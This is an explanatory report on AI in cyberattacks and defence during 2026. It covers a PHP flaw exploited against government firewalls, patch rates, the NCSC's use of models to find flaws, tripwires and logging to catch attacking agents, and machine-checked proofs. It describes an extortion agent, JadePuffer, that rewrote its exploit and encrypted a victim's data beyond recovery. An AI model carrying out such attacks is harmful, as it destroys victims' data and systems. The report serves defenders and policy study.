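The most serious documented attack shows the same difficulty. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* describes research on it by the security company Dream. The attackers found 19,000 firewalls on the internet and picked 240 vulnerable ones, but broke into only 24, even though the firewalls' software let them work out the memory layout in advance. In one network with links to the US government, they reached the server that managed the firewalls and stole passwords for the central directory of user accounts. Dream found Claude Code on the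 attackers' systems, along with hacking tools set up for DeepSeek and Kimi, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

The true damage could be larger, because one version of the attack only reads memory, which may contain passwords and access keys, and leaves no malware behind. *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, points out that owners of exposed servers can't prove that nobody read their memory, and that thieves often use stolen logins weeks later. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light only after weeks or months.

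None of these accounts describes the mass takeover of websites that many people feared. Most site owners were slow to patch, so they were lucky that the attack took so much work to adapt to each target. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that still did not show a fixed version the day after the release.

| Who installs the updates | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
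|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The server's owner | 12.5% | 22.7% |

The figures for owners may be somewhat too low, because some systems install a fix without changing the version number. But many sites could not get an official fix. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer support.

This luck is unlikely to last. The obstacle was the skilled work each target required, and in Hacktron's test the leading models did that work in hours. If an agent could work through a long series of such adaptations unaided, slow patching would lead to much more damage next time.

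### Defending with AI

The same skills help defenders find flaws first. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Project DROMOS, a pilot in which the NCSC used leading models to search British government code. It found hundreds of potential flaws, though people still have to establish how many are real and fix them. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026), Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says that AI has found flaws in government systems that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. Google has built Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown flaws, and CodeMender, an agent that repairs them.

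Attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is published. Hacktron's research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more were using it within a week. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). That is partly because researchers point their agents at sensitive software. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator and does not yet consider it a trend.

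A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, so nobody has to find them one at a time. Experts once needed 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, was secure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. The proofs cover only the properties someone chose to state. For example, some show that a test program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof might have caught the PHP flaws, but it wouldn't protect against a leaked password.

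Defenders can also take advantage of agents' conspicuous activity. The NCSC's plan of 24 November, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, recommends thorough logging, limits on how many requests an account can send, and error messages that give an agent no useful information. It also recommends tripwires, such as a fake password where no employee would look, which raise an alarm and use up the agent's time and budget. If an agent had a 5% chance of touching one at each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, it would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time.

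Google expects the tools to become stealthier, so the noise may not last. The noise was also ambiguous in the PHP case, where about a third of the scanning traffic that Fastly saw was labeled defensive by its senders.

Attackers' mistakes limit the attackers' profits more than the victims' losses. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an extortion attack called JadePuffer, in which an agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds and carried on. The agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it encrypted the victim's data in a way that did not allow recovery. The criminal might never have been paid, but the victim would still have lost the data.

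### Does attack or defence gain more?

Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, expects defenders to win in the end. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) argues that developers will build AI's flaw-finding into software development, making code harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he sees a "critical window of risk" in which attackers use the same abilities against existing software. Chichester also hopes AI will let defenders get ahead of threats.

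Chichester's colleague Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more worried about the coming years. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon says attackers can simply set agents to work, whereas defenders must first show that an automatic action won't harm the business. Chismon therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. Defensive measures can cause such harm. According to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said in November that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a multi-day outage on the internal network of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency.

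Slow patching becomes more dangerous as the number of known flaws grows. In a steady state,

open flaws = flaws disclosed per month × average months until the fix is in place

Suppose the imaginary freight company has to install 20 fixes a month and takes six weeks to install each one. It then has 30 unfixed flaws at any time. If the number of disclosed flaws that affect it rises as fast as Google's total did between January and August 2026, it will have 64. To stay at 30, it would have to install each fix in less than three weeks. IPinfo reports that by October and November the US vulnerability database was publishing more than 17,000 flaws a month, so the company would have to be faster still. Attackers use so few of the flaws that the company can greatly reduce the danger by fixing those first, but it must know which they are.

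DeSouza and Chismon disagree less than they seem to, because deSouza is describing new software and Chismon the systems that organisations already run. Judging by the PHP figures, the outcome for now seems to depend on who has to install updates. Where one company installed them for thousands of customers, defence was nearly complete in two days, and AI could make that company faster. Where each owner had to act, most did nothing for two weeks. The NCSC's annual review predicts a similar split, with well-resourced organisations gaining most from defensive AI and those with old technology becoming more attractive targets, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*.

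Britain is trying to spread the gains through Cyber Shield, a national programme of automated defence. The Record reports that the programme will pair agents that probe systems for weaknesses with agents that defend those systems, under the control of the systems' owners. The government has committed £60 million to the first phase. Chismon still warns organisations not to wait for the programme.

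### The basic measures

The NCSC dealt with 337 incidents that needed its support in the year to August 2026. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting an internet-facing application, sending phishing messages, misusing a valid account or breaking in through a remote-access service.

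The NCSC and Google differ slightly on how agents got into systems in the attacks of autumn 2026. The NCSC says the frameworks used default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weaknesses in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, and not known software flaws. Google's analysts also blame stolen credentials, but they add unpatched systems. Verizon's figures for breaches in general support Google on patching. According to Mishcon de Reya, they show that attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a flaw, up from 20% a year earlier.

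The NCSC's advice covers both problems. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the NCSC tells organisations to keep devices up to date, limit administrator access, back up important files and take as many services as possible off the open internet. The table pairs such measures with cases where they would probably have helped.

| Measure | Case |
|---|---|
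| Install fixes within days | exploit_agent's attacks on newly patched web applications |
| Take management pages off the internet | The 24 firewalls that attackers breached through the PHP flaws |
| Replace default and leaked passwords | The simple break-ins behind the NCSC's November warning |
| Replace exposed keys and end open sessions | The theft of 3.2 million records of customer settings from the platform Zeabur |
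| Back up important files | The unrecoverable data in the JadePuffer attack |

Organisations are most likely to neglect the fourth. Zeabur had replaced its keys after an incident in August but missed some administrator credentials, and the thief used those. Resetting a password doesn't help if the attacker has copied the cookie that keeps a user signed in. In September, Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, advised customers of Citrix's NetScaler products to look for signs of a break-in before patching two exploited flaws, because the patch may leave the attacker inside.
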